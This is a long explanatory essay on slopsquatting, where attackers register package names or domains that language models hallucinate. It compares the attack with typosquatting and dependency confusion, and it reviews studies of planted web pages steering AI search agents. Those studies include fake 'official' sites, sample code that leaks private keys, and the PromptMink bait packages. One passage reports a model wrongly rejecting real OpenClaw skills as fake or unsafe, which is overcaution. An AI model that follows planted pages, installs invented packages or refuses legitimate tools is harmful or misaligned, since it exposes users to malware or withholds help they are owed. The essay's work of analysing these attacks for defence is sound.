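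Lanyado does not give the dummy's download count or explain how he used it to reach that figure. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower number, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code caused the downloads. The 30,000 downloads come to about 330 a day, and a single automated build system that reinstalls its packages on every run can account for many of those, so the figure is not a count of people.

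A more basic limitation of the dummy package as a control is that it only shows how often scanners fetch a name that nobody wants. Many people could try to install huggingface-cli without having asked a model, because users type that name to run the tool, which makes it the obvious guess for the package name.

People often make this kind of mistake. In a second investigation, *npx Confusion*, Eriksen searched the documentation and code of npm packages for npx commands that referred to unregistered names. Aikido registered 128 of these names, the first 14 in July 2025. By late January 2026, they had 121,539 downloads in total. The most downloaded was openapi-generator-cli, which people use in place of the real @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. It got 3,994 downloads in one week.

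By comparison, react-codeshift got one to four downloads a day, although a GitHub search returned about a third as many results for it (215 against 650). Some of the 121,539 downloads may also have started with an AI assistant that had learned a wrong command from the documentation. But the names came from existing documentation and code, and Eriksen first noticed the problem when he followed a project's official instructions.

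A better control for Lanyado's test would have been a package named after another popular command, one whose real package has a different name that models get right. If huggingface-cli had drawn many more downloads than this control, the extra downloads would probably have come from models.

Lanyado also found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. Alibaba, for example, included it in the installation instructions for a research project. Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the hallucinated command. This may be right, but Lanyado does not show where the command came from. Either way, readers who followed the instructions would have installed the package without having to ask a model.

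The test shows that many people or machines will install a package published under a previously unregistered name that models suggest, but it is not a case of criminals using such a name. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes Lanyado's empty package, although its headline attributes the method to hackers.

### What the downloads of unused-imports can show

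Articles about slopsquatting often cite the npm package unused-imports as a real attack. The package did run hostile code. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (October 27, 2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a dependency that ran during installation and looked for access tokens.

The package was part of a campaign that Koi Security, a security company, named PhantomRaven. Koi found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in all. Each contained only a harmless line of code that printed a greeting. But its list of dependencies included a web address, so npm fetched a second package from the attacker's server and ran it. Scanners that checked only the contents of the npm registry detected nothing malicious.

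Koi writes that the attacker chose the names to exploit hallucinations, and that some victims installed the packages on an AI's advice. But it publishes no model output containing any of the names, and no evidence of where the victims got the names.

The name unused-imports has a simpler explanation. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for the code checker ESLint. According to its instructions, which Socket reproduces, users can omit the "eslint-plugin-" part when they list the add-on in their settings. Thousands of projects may therefore correctly list "unused-imports" in their settings, and a person or a model could easily mistake it for the package's name.

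Many of the campaign's other names also omit the first part of a real package name. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) identified 88 more packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They call the naming strategy slopsquatting, but they describe one group of names as a bet that developers would leave out a prefix, which is a human mistake. Other names copied a company's private packages, and Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) reports imitations of brands such as Adobe and Airbnb. The attacker seems to have collected names that somebody might install for any reason. Models may well suggest some of these names, but no one has published a test of whether they do.

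The campaign's purpose is also in dispute. In March 2026, a person who said they had made the packages told Endor Labs that they had no malicious intent. They said they had collected the data to prove to organisations that their systems were vulnerable, and possibly to claim rewards for reporting it. Misal and Raj found that the code took email addresses and details of the machine and its build system. It apparently took no passwords or tokens, which conflicts with the accounts of Koi and OSV. Misal and Raj still considered it malware at first, because an honest experiment would have needed much less data and would have been labelled as one.

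Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* describes 33 more packages that appeared up to April 26, 2026, and attributes them to the same person. The new code deleted its own traces and blocked investigators' requests to its server. The code included a comment that the package was for security testing, which Mend.io reads as an attempt at plausible deniability.

Durnas reports that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV listed it as malicious. That is too many to dismiss as the burst of automated downloads that follows a new release, so something was still requesting the name. Durnas suggests the requests may have come from AI recommendations, old documentation, or other packages that list it as a dependency. The download count can't distinguish between these sources, and it doesn't measure infections. npm has replaced the package with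 a placeholder, and if it did so before February, those downloads fetched nothing harmful. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but acknowledges that Aikido can't prove why attackers choose the names they do.

### The August 2026 campaign

In early August 2026, an attacker published roughly 800 malicious packages on npm within about two days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counted 788, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846. Many news reports call the campaign WEL1DROPPER, after a web domain the malware used.

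The packages posed as small software kits, such as kits for mobile payments. When a program loaded one, the package identified the operating system and downloaded a malicious program built for Windows, macOS or Linux. If the attacker's main servers were unreachable, the package could assemble the malicious program from text stored in domain-name records. The packages did not need an installation script, so npm's new default of blocking those scripts would not have stopped them.

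OpenSourceMalware's headline is more definite than its text about whether these names came from language models. Its researcher Paul McCarty said the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Neither he nor the full report describes asking a model for such names. If all of them had come from language models, this would be by far the largest slopsquatting attack on record.

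Sonatype found that the attacker was generating the names automatically by joining words such as "bigops" and "bnpl" to other words. It never mentions slopsquatting, and a language model would be unlikely to suggest "bigops" to someone asking for help with an ordinary programming task.

The attacker may instead have been copying the names of companies' private packages, hoping that the companies' build tools would mistakenly fetch public packages with the same names. Security researchers call this method dependency confusion, and some details fit it. BNPL stands for "buy now, pay later", and one of Sonatype's examples contains the name of Dolyame, a Russian service of that kind. The macOS version of the malware contained addresses at Russian financial companies, including one that began with "nexus", the name of a popular program for storing a company's private packages. The packages also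 had unusually high version numbers, often beginning with 35, and some build tools choose the highest version they can find. Neither report concludes that this was dependency confusion, and OpenSourceMalware could not tell whether the addresses were targets, decoys or something else.

News coverage soon left out the uncertainty. Loupia's (2026) headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, stated that the packages exploited AI hallucinations, while ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) described the same packages as typosquatting. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype says how many people installed them.

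### How common are proven attacks?

No documented case meets all three conditions of the strict test. The malicious npm package in Churilov's study meets two of them, and no other documented case meets the same two. The phishing domains reported by Unit 42 fall short in a similar way, because nobody has shown that a model sent anyone to them.

A few anecdotes describe malicious packages under invented names, but they are impossible to check. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already filled with malware. The engineer looked at the source, saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. This would be the best example, but Churchill does not name the package, so nobody else can confirm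 when the attacker registered it or what it contained.

In The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025), Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs Socket, also describes a criminal who asked ChatGPT for realistic variants of real package names and automated the creation of thousands of packages. That scheme did not depend on ChatGPT suggesting the same names to victims. In the PromptMink campaign, attackers instead write persuasive package documentation that leads models to recommend the package.

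The lack of proven cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. The victim's computer records which package it installed, but usually not why. Seth Larson told The Register that nobody can probably count the installs caused by hallucinations unless AI companies share more data. He pointed out that people also try to install nonexistent packages because they mistype a name, confuse a package with the module it contains, or look for an internal package in a public registry.

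Still, attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods. Publishing is free, so they can upload hundreds of names in two days without querying a model, and a single error in popular documentation can bring a package hundreds of downloads a day. Slopsquatting takes more preparation, and only a small share of invented names are likely to attract many installs. Until more cases appear, it is reasonable to treat slopsquatting as a method that works in tests and that criminals may occasionally use, but not as a major source of malware on npm and PyPI.

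## How does it differ from typosquatting and other attacks on names?

Long before language models existed, attackers were registering names that people request by mistake. Slopsquatting and its relatives have four precedents: typosquatting, combosquatting, dependency confusion and the re-registration of abandoned names. The attacks differ in who makes the mistake, how an attacker can predict it, how often it recurs and what a defender can detect.

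### Typosquatting

A typosquatter registers a misspelling of a popular name and waits for someone to type it. Programmers measure how close two names are by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one into the other. In the standard version, Levenshtein distance, each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. For example, "request" is one edit from "requests", a popular Python library. Attackers have used the name "reqeusts", which is two edits from "requests" because both swapped letters need replacing. A common variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.

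A program can list every name within one edit of a popular package, but the list doesn't show which names people will type. Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, investigated this for his bachelor's thesis, summarised in his *Typosquatting package managers* (2016). He uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. Algorithms generated 166 of the names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. The others included misspellings he thought of himself and the names of modules that come with a language and so need no package. During installation, each package sent the machine's IP address, operating system and user rights to a university server, then warned the user about the probable mistake.

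Reports came from 17,289 different IP addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI. The code ran with administrator rights on machines at no less than 43.6% of the addresses. An office can share one address and a single machine can use several, so the total is not a count of people.

A few names drew most of the installs. The average package had 92, but urllib2 had 3,929 in almost two weeks, and bs4 averaged 366 a day. In Python 2, urllib2 was a built-in module, so nobody needed to install it, and bs4 is the name that programs use to import the package beautifulsoup4. People typed the names they intended but were wrong about what the package was called, a mistake that language models also often make.

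Tschacher also collected past installation commands from 1,454 machines and searched them for more wrong names. One name appeared on 90 machines. An attacker could have registered that name next and searched each new set of victims' commands for more.

Later attackers also relied on more than typing errors. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (*Beyond Typosquatting*, 2023) sorted 1,232 documented attacks that used confusing package names into 13 categories. They classed 82% as exploiting confusion about meaning or form, such as a missing prefix, reordered words or different punctuation. That figure falls to 43% without one large Ruby campaign that only changed punctuation. Several categories also fit names from the cases above, such as unused-imports and openapi-generator-cli.

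Human mistakes can be as persistent as a model's. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered the Ruby package bundle, which only installs bundler, the package people usually want. It had 8 million downloads by December 2025, according to Nesbitt's *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025), or roughly 1,500 a day. Some downloads were probably automated, but many people must have made the same mistake independently.

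### Combosquatting

Phantom squatting most closely resembles combosquatting, which adds ordinary words to a brand name. For a fictional brand called Northbank, northbank-billing.example would be a combosquat and northbnak.example would be a typosquat.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) searched 468 billion domain-name records from almost six years for 268 trademarks popular in the United States. It found 2.7 million combosquatting domains, about 100 times the number of typosquatting domains. Combosquatting was still the most common kind of domain squatting in 2022, according to Akamai's *The Most Common Combosquatting Keyword Is “Support”*.

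Criminals tended to choose words related to the brand's business, and 40% of the domains contained just one added word. Even so, Kintis and colleagues note that combosquatting "lacks generative models". A simple rule can produce every one-letter misspelling of a brand, but no rule produces every word someone might plausibly add to it. A language model can now suggest those words, and its users are most likely to see the domains it gives most often.

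Ordinary combosquatting and phantom squatting can use the same domain. In combosquatting, the criminal usually has to show or send people the link, and the victim wrongly assumes that a domain containing a company's brand name belongs to that company. In phantom squatting, the model supplies the domain in answer to the victim's question, which may make the victim trust it more.

Defenders were slow to find combosquatting domains even when criminals advertised them. In records that end in 2016, almost 60% of the abusive domains remained for more than 1,000 days, and 20% reached a public block list only about 100 days after they first appeared. In the recent text-message campaign Unit 42 investigated, most domains were active for less than a week, so survival for years is no longer typical of every kind of phishing.

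### Dependency confusion

Dependency confusion exploits a company's software settings, which let a public package take the place of a private one with the same name.

Alex Birsan demonstrated this in 2021. According to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021), he collected the names of private packages from companies' public code, such as the JavaScript their websites send to browsers. He published packages under those names with higher version numbers, and the companies' tools installed them as updates. The packages were harmless and only reported back to him. The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple Google Microsoft* reports that he published more than 200 packages and reached over 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. The companies had authorised such tests through bug-bounty programs or agreements.

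The developers at those companies had used the correct package names. The mistake was in the configuration, and it could recur at every update until someone fixed it.

An attacker has to discover each company's private names, but companies sometimes reveal them. Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, found that iPhone apps often include the names and version numbers of internal libraries in files that anyone with the app can read. They demonstrated the attack against apps from nine companies, including Microsoft. A company can defend itself by checking whether anyone has published a package under one of its private names, but it can't check every name that a model might invent.

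Nesbitt has noted that language models and dependency confusion could make each other worse. An invented name is almost certainly missing from the private registry where a company keeps its own packages. If the company's tools then try the public registry, they will find whatever an attacker has published under that name, and the attacker doesn't need a high version number. A model may also have learned real private names from leaked code, so an attacker who registers names the model suggests could match some of them without researching any company. Nesbitt called this combination speculative and knew of no real case.

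### Abandoned domains and account names

Some wrong identifiers were once correct. A project moves, a company lets its domain expire or a developer deletes an account, but the old address remains in the model's training data. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates stale links from hallucinated ones by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classifies a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated otherwise, although the archive may have missed some real pages.

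Besides the names with a history of malware, the models Churilov tested suggested the names of 15 npm packages that their owners had withdrawn, 14 of them before the test.

When a developer renames a GitHub account, the old repository addresses keep working because GitHub redirects them to the new ones. The redirect ends if someone else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original. From then on, anyone who uses the old address gets that person's code. An expired domain is easier to notice because its links usually stop working before an attacker buys it.

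Schmidt and colleagues found that 162 of 9,212 iPhone apps (1.76%) used a library that an outsider could take over through an abandoned domain or GitHub account. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found the same weakness in servers that provide tools to agents. Of the 1,379 dead links to these servers that it examined, 212 led to GitHub accounts that anyone could register again.

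GitHub permanently retires some old names, including those of repositories that people copied at least 100 times in a week. This protects names that were once popular, but not invented paths, which had no earlier repository.

An attacker can sometimes hijack a legitimate package through an expired domain. If the package's maintainer registered with an email address at that domain, the domain's new owner can receive the maintainer's password-reset messages and take over the account. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that the registry had withdrawn its approval of more than 1,800 email addresses since early June 2025 because their domains were expiring. When a model recommends a hijacked package, the name is correct, so checking the spelling would not help the user.

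### Do invented names look like real ones?

Some articles claim that similarity filters can't catch slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting typosquatting and the new software supply chain attacks* says this is because invented names "look nothing like real packages".

That is wrong for many of the names that models share. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 are one edit from a registered package, and these account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions (58%). The pattern appears mainly in Python. On npm, only 5 of the 16 shared names are one edit away, and they account for 25 of 209 mentions.

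However, a filter might not catch all 54. Churilov compared the names with every registered package, including obscure ones, while similarity filters usually compare new names with popular packages. A filter that used every package would reject many harmless names, because large registries are crowded. PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million. With 26 letters, ten digits and a hyphen available, an eight-character name has about 620 possible neighbours at one edit and well over 100,000 at two. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names were within two edits of a registered package, and he concluded that little can be learned from this. Some matches at one edit must also be coincidences, but estimating how many would require the same measurement for ordinary new names.

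For the 2024 models, by contrast, Gooding reports that only 13% of invented names were one-character typos and another 38% were moderately similar to real names, which leaves about half with little resemblance. The two results can both be right, because the older figures include huge numbers of rare names from small models, while Churilov's 104 are names that five large models all invented. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, cite the 2024 study as evidence that invented names cluster close to real ones, but the 13% figure gives that reading little support.

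Edit distance also misses names that resemble real ones in meaning. The invented react-codeshift is five edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift, the two tools it blends, but it would look plausible to a programmer who knows both. Another name, unused-imports, is 14 edits from the package it imitates. Even among 40 past typosquats in a sample that Nesbitt cites, only 18 were within two edits of their targets. Neupane and colleagues wrote broader rules that cover word order, grammar and meaning, but these flagged 360,333 pairs of names on npm, too many for people to review.

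Similarity filters should stop some invented names and miss others. Researchers could measure the share that a filter stops by running a registry's actual filter on the lists of invented names they have already collected.

If a filter misses a name and an attacker registers it, the name will also pass any check against a list of existing packages, as Spracklen and colleagues warn. Hillah and colleagues look for a recent first release and missing author details, but these remaining clues are weaker because many legitimate new packages share them.

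### What is new

| Attack | Whose error? | How does the attacker predict it? | How often does it recur? | What can a defender detect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person who mistypes or misremembers a name | By listing misspellings and guessing common misconceptions | Rarely for one person, but steadily across many | Similarity to a popular name |
| Combosquatting | A person who trusts any domain that contains the brand | By adding words that suit the brand | Whenever the attacker reaches new people | The brand in a new domain, and often the message with the link |
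| Dependency confusion | A company whose tools accept public packages in place of private ones | By finding leaked private names | At each update, until the company fixes its settings | A public package with a private name, often with a high version number |
| Abandoned names | A person, program or model that uses an old address | By checking old links for expired domains and free account names | Until someone corrects the address or the model | An expired registration or a new owner |
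| Slopsquatting, phantom squatting and HalluSquatting | A language model | By asking the model many questions | Sometimes in nearly every answer, until the model or assistant changes | A missing resource before registration, and a new one afterwards |

Many people made the same mistakes before language models existed, as the installs of urllib2 show. But a model can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks a similar question, including careful typists who would never have thought of that name. The mistake may also disappear for all of them when the company updates the model, whereas people have been confusing bundle with bundler for more than a decade.

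Machines also installed malicious packages without supervision before agents existed, but in Birsan's test they used names that developers had chosen correctly. An agent can choose the wrong name itself and then install the package with that name, so the user may never see it.

The biggest difference is that an attacker can test names cheaply before registering any. Tschacher had to publish packages to learn which wrong names people used, and Birsan had to look for private names at one company after another. With a language model, the attacker pays only for the queries needed to estimate how often each wrong name appears. But a misspelling of a very popular package may still bring in more victims than a name the model invents every time it is asked a certain question, if few people ask that question.

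## How does it differ from search-engine poisoning, and can attackers steer the answer?

In search-engine poisoning, an attacker manipulates search rankings so that a malicious page appears among the top results. The attack doesn't depend on anyone getting a name wrong, because people find the page while searching for something they want. Many AI assistants now search the web before they answer, so an attacker who controls some of the pages they find may be able to change the answer instead of having to predict it.

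### How a bad page reaches the top

Search engines judge a page partly by its text, the links that point to it and the reputation of its site, and attackers can fake all three. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual tricks in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. A link farm is a large network of poor sites that link to one another to raise their scores. Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search phrases that may be unrelated to its content. Other attackers exploit a flaw in a reputable site so that it forwards visitors to their own page, which benefits from the site's reputation. In cloaking, the attacker's server shows the search engine a harmless page and human visitors something else. Unit 42 adds that underground sellers offer fake traffic and popularity.

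Attackers can also buy an advert instead of manipulating search rankings. *ScamWorld* (2026) describes a fake Aldi shop that appeared as a sponsored listing on Google Search. For that study, researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent web-browsing agents to them. The agents ran on six models, and the sites deceived them in 11 to 35% of cases. When asked to assess the sites, the same agents recognised many of the scams that had deceived them.

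### Predicting and steering

An attacker can predict which name a model will suggest and place a malicious resource there, or can steer the model into suggesting the attacker's resource by changing what the model or its search tool reads.

| | Predicting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the identifier? | The model | The attacker |
| What does the attacker need? | A recurring wrong name that is free to register | Pages that the assistant finds and relies on |
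| What would stop it? | The model no longer gives the name, or a registry blocks it | The search engine drops the pages, or the model gives them less weight |
| What can a defender see beforehand? | A new registration | Pages that promote the same resource |

A model that never invented a name would be immune to prediction, but an attacker could still steer it.

The two methods can also work together. Suppose a developer asks for a way to read PDF invoices, and the assistant comes up with the nonexistent package example-invoice-reader, then checks the name with a web search. Normally it would find nothing and look for another package. But an attacker who has predicted the name can register it and publish a manual, a tutorial and a forum post that recommends it. The search then appears to confirm the assistant's choice. The attacker hardly has to compete for a high ranking, because nobody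 else has written about a package that did not exist.

An attacker can also predict what an assistant will search for. Many assistants rewrite a user's question into one or more search queries, and Chen, Hong and colleagues tested whether web pages could exploit this. They had a model generate likely queries and put them into web pages. They compared these pages with plain ones and with seven other designs, using 50 websites for each. They asked AI search tools to recommend products from those sites. On four of the seven tools that opened the sites, the pages with predicted queries turned up at least twice as often as the plain ones. On one tool they turned up less often. On six of the seven tools, breaking the text into shorter paragraphs worked better than adding queries. The sites competed only with one another, so the test doesn't show that either change would help a page compete with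 the rest of the web.

### A paid campaign on three platforms

The best-measured steering campaign promotes ordinary products. Companies now pay for "generative engine optimization", the writing and placing of web content so that AI assistants will use it. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such network on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They collected the articles of 1,985 accounts and classified 466,357 of those articles as paid promotion. They inferred payment from the articles and the accounts' behaviour, except for the two articles they had ordered themselves.

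The network does not seem to write for human readers. On Bilibili, one of the three platforms, its median account had nine followers. Articles that rank or recommend products rose from 16% to 57% of promotions on the network's main accounts there between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in product categories the network targets. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Neither figure applies to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose topics on which the network had published heavily.

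The articles' effect on the answers is less clear. In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. Clients with more articles were not named more often, so some may have been named because they were already well known.

The effect is easier to trace for one client, a bicycle brand. In just over two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named it, many of them presenting it as the "king" of a traditional hierarchy of makers. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. Stronger evidence came from a consumer programme on Chinese national television in March 2026. It showed a service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product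 as the best of its kind within days. Because the product didn't exist, an earlier reputation couldn't explain its ranking.

A criminal could use the same service, or copy it, to promote a package or a download page.

### Old tricks and planted evidence

Classic search-engine poisoning tricks work poorly against AI search. Chen, Hong and colleagues collected 1,000 pages that had used these tricks to rank on Google, then gave the same search terms to nine AI search tools, three times each. The tools kept the page out of the final answer in 99.78% of cases.

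This doesn't mean the tools recognised the pages as malicious. Each page had ranked for one exact query, and the tools often rewrote the query or used a different search engine. When the researchers put the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the page. ChatGPT did not search at all for 75.8% of the terms, mostly because it treated the keywords as a statement. A tool also passed the test if it left out that page but cited another malicious one.

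Models are easier to mislead once a planted page gets into their search results. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced one to three of ten real Google results with their own entries and gave the results to 13 models. The 44 questions asked for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. On average, the models recommended the planted product or service in 13.4% of cases. The rate was 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

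Hidden instructions to the model succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. A single page from a fake institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases. The rate rose to 24.8% with three pages that seemed to agree independently, and to 37.2% with three pages that cited one another. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rate for seemingly independent pages rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three. Neither repeating the same page nor changing its position in the results made a clear difference. An attacker therefore gains more from several different-looking pages than from one page at the top of the results.

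These rates apply only once the attacker has got the pages into the results, which Chen, Hong and colleagues found difficult with the older techniques.

The models ranked very differently on agent skills. Chen, Ren and colleagues planted three pages promoting an invented skill and tested this in 18 scenarios. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the skill in 17 of them, although it had recommended the planted product in only 0.8% of the main cases. GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers think GPT models rely more on their training data than on search results. That would protect them on questions about familiar products, but it can't help with a skill missing from that data.

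Claude's perfect score came with a loss of usefulness. In ten tests without any planted pages, it gave no useful answer about skills for the assistant OpenClaw, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe, although both are real.

Sellers can also mislead a model by rewriting their own pages. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried 22 kinds of rewriting in 600 cases. The rewriting raised the rate at which models recommended flawed products by up to 83.2 percentage points, though most increases were presumably smaller.

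### How often AI search cites malicious pages

Estimates range from less than 1% to about a third, because researchers have asked very different questions.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, used 55,936 queries, mostly on topics popular in the summer of 2025. They counted a cited domain as malicious if at least two security companies had flagged it on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many such companies. By this measure, 0.23 to 0.34% of the domains cited by six AI search tools were malicious, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. The AI tools also cited about half as many domains per answer. But these figures leave out malicious sites that security companies had not yet discovered, which would include most newly planted pages.

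In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) started instead from 100 known malicious websites. They had a model pick five keywords to describe each site and gave these to seven AI search tools. Of the 700 responses, 34% cited a harmful site, and 24% did so without a warning or a link to the real site. Because the keywords came from harmful pages, the searches were much more likely than usual to find such pages. The researchers also counted piracy, gambling and adult sites as harmful, many of which would not steal anything from a visitor.

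Luo and colleagues say that ordinary questions are safer than lists of keywords, but the total number of unflagged harmful citations across all seven tools barely changed, from 169 with keywords to 165 with questions. The number fell from 12 to 5 in 100 for ChatGPT Search but rose from 32 to 40 for the Chinese assistant Kimi.

AI search seems about as safe as ordinary search for everyday questions. The risk is concentrated in topics where attackers have already put up pages, such as cryptocurrency wallets.

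### Sites that call themselves official

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a site could pass as the official one. They built a website for a fictional organisation and, about three weeks later, an imitation under a similar domain. The imitation had "(Official Website)" in its title and carried a warning not to trust the original. They then asked about the organisation on Perplexity, using eight different models. The answers from all eight presented the imitation as official and warned users about the original.

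This was an easy target because nothing else on the web could contradict the imitation, whereas a real bank has thousands of pages that link to its true address. The eight models also shared Perplexity's search system, so the result is closer to one test than to eight. The findings do apply directly to names that a model has invented, since those have no genuine pages either.

In a related test, the researchers published a manual for a fictional cryptocurrency platform. All eight models copied its sample code, which would have sent the user's secret key to the platform's server. Genuine services often require this too, so the code itself had no obvious warning sign, and the models' error was treating the platform as real.

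Attackers can sometimes sway a model's judgment by putting a claim in the domain name itself. *ClaimMirage* asked five open models to judge imitation domains without seeing the websites. In one setting, adding terms such as "not-phishing" cut Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate by 45.3 percentage points compared with adding similar-looking neutral terms. Terms such as "official" usually had little effect when the models also had the brand's real domain for comparison, and often made them more suspicious when they didn't.

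Documented victims are rare. Luo and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT Search. The code directed him to a fake service for the cryptocurrency network Solana. He sent it his private key, and thieves emptied his account within 30 minutes. Nobody has shown how the fake service got into the answer. Its owners may have manipulated the search results, or the search may have found it without any manipulation.

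Criminals plant contact details too, but there is less evidence that assistants repeat them. Tang and colleagues came across accounts that mainly advertised fake customer-service hotlines, but excluded them as a separate operation. Their study therefore doesn't show whether any assistant repeated the numbers.

### PromptMink

PromptMink is a malware campaign that may have steered coding agents towards malicious packages. The security company ReversingLabs found 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months (Pezo, 2026, *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*).

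The attackers published bait packages that offered functions for cryptocurrency projects. These contained no malicious code themselves, but they listed other packages as dependencies, some of which stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on October 7, 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. The bait packages could therefore keep building a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious ones. Later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers remote access to the machine.

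ReversingLabs found two cases in which an AI agent used one of the bait packages. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote that one package had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. On February 28, someone added the same package to an automated trading program, in an update that lists Claude Opus as co-author.

Pezo infers from the large number of packages and their boastful documentation that coding agents "might have been" the real targets. But boastful documentation attracts people too. The record of the update shows that Claude worked on it, not whether Claude chose the package or a developer asked for it. The bot's post gives a reason for choosing the package but doesn't show that the documentation led to that choice. Pezo also writes that the packages have fooled agents more successfully than humans, without giving a count for either. Attackers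 can test their documentation on a model before publishing it, but Pezo offers no evidence that these attackers did.

Researchers could test the inference by giving coding agents the same tasks with the original documentation and with a plain version, then comparing how often the agents chose the package.

ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, because of its targets, its persistence and the way it set up its servers. The security company Panther found that the campaign's tools overlap with those of another North Korean campaign. Panther counted nine new packages in the first eight days of May 2026, so publicity had not stopped the attackers.

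### Is it safer to search?

The tests by Spira and colleagues showed that searching for the address of a recent project is much safer than relying on the model's memory. Without a search, more than a quarter of the models' answers gave a path that an attacker could have registered. Manipulated pages would have to mislead more than a quarter of all searches to do as much harm. Only two of the 13 models tested by Chen, Ren and colleagues recommended the planted product or service that often, even with planted pages guaranteed a place in the results. Searching adds little for old and famous projects, because models rarely get their addresses wrong.

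Searching can make other answers worse. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers about risky medical treatments with and without Google Search. With search, the agent was more inclined to endorse the treatments, often because it found unreliable sources such as personal blogs. A software project has one correct address, which many independent pages repeat, whereas anyone can publish an opinion about a treatment or a product.

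The attacker's task also depends on what the assistant searches for. If it looks for the project's own website and takes the package name from there, an attacker has to outrank or imitate the real project. If it searches for a name it has already guessed, a planted page may be the only match.

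## What can registries and marketplaces do?

Registries and marketplaces can keep a name from attackers by refusing to let anyone register it. This works no matter which model suggests the name, and it protects even people and agents who don't check a name before using it. Choosing which names to block is hard because honest developers follow the same naming habits as models.

### Names that PyPI and npm refuse

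PyPI checks the name of every new project and rejects the upload if any check fails. The blog kelaenderkoe.pages.dev describes the order of these checks, based on PyPI's public source code.

1. The name may contain only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores.
2. It may not match a module that comes with Python.
3. It may not match an existing project, ignoring capitals and the choice of punctuation.
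4. It may not be on PyPI's list of prohibited names.
5. It may not look like an existing project. PyPI removes the punctuation, turns every i and l into 1 and every o into 0, and compares the results. The name bloom-filter fails because BloomFilter exists and both become b100mf11ter.
6. It may not be a common typing error for any of the 200 projects that others rely on most.

The second check should prevent a repeat of urllib2, one of the most-installed packages in Tschacher's 2016 experiment. The sixth check covers only 200 of PyPI's 857,000 projects.

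npm tightened its rules in 2017. That year, an attacker imitated the popular tool cross-env with a package called crossenv, and more than 700 machines downloaded it, according to *Typosquatting in package managers*. As npm's *New Package Moniker rules* explains, npm now removes the punctuation from each new name and rejects the name if the result matches an existing package. It advises rejected developers to publish under their own account's prefix, as in @account/json-stream. That option is little use to an attacker, because a model that suggests the plain name doesn't send anyone to the prefixed one.

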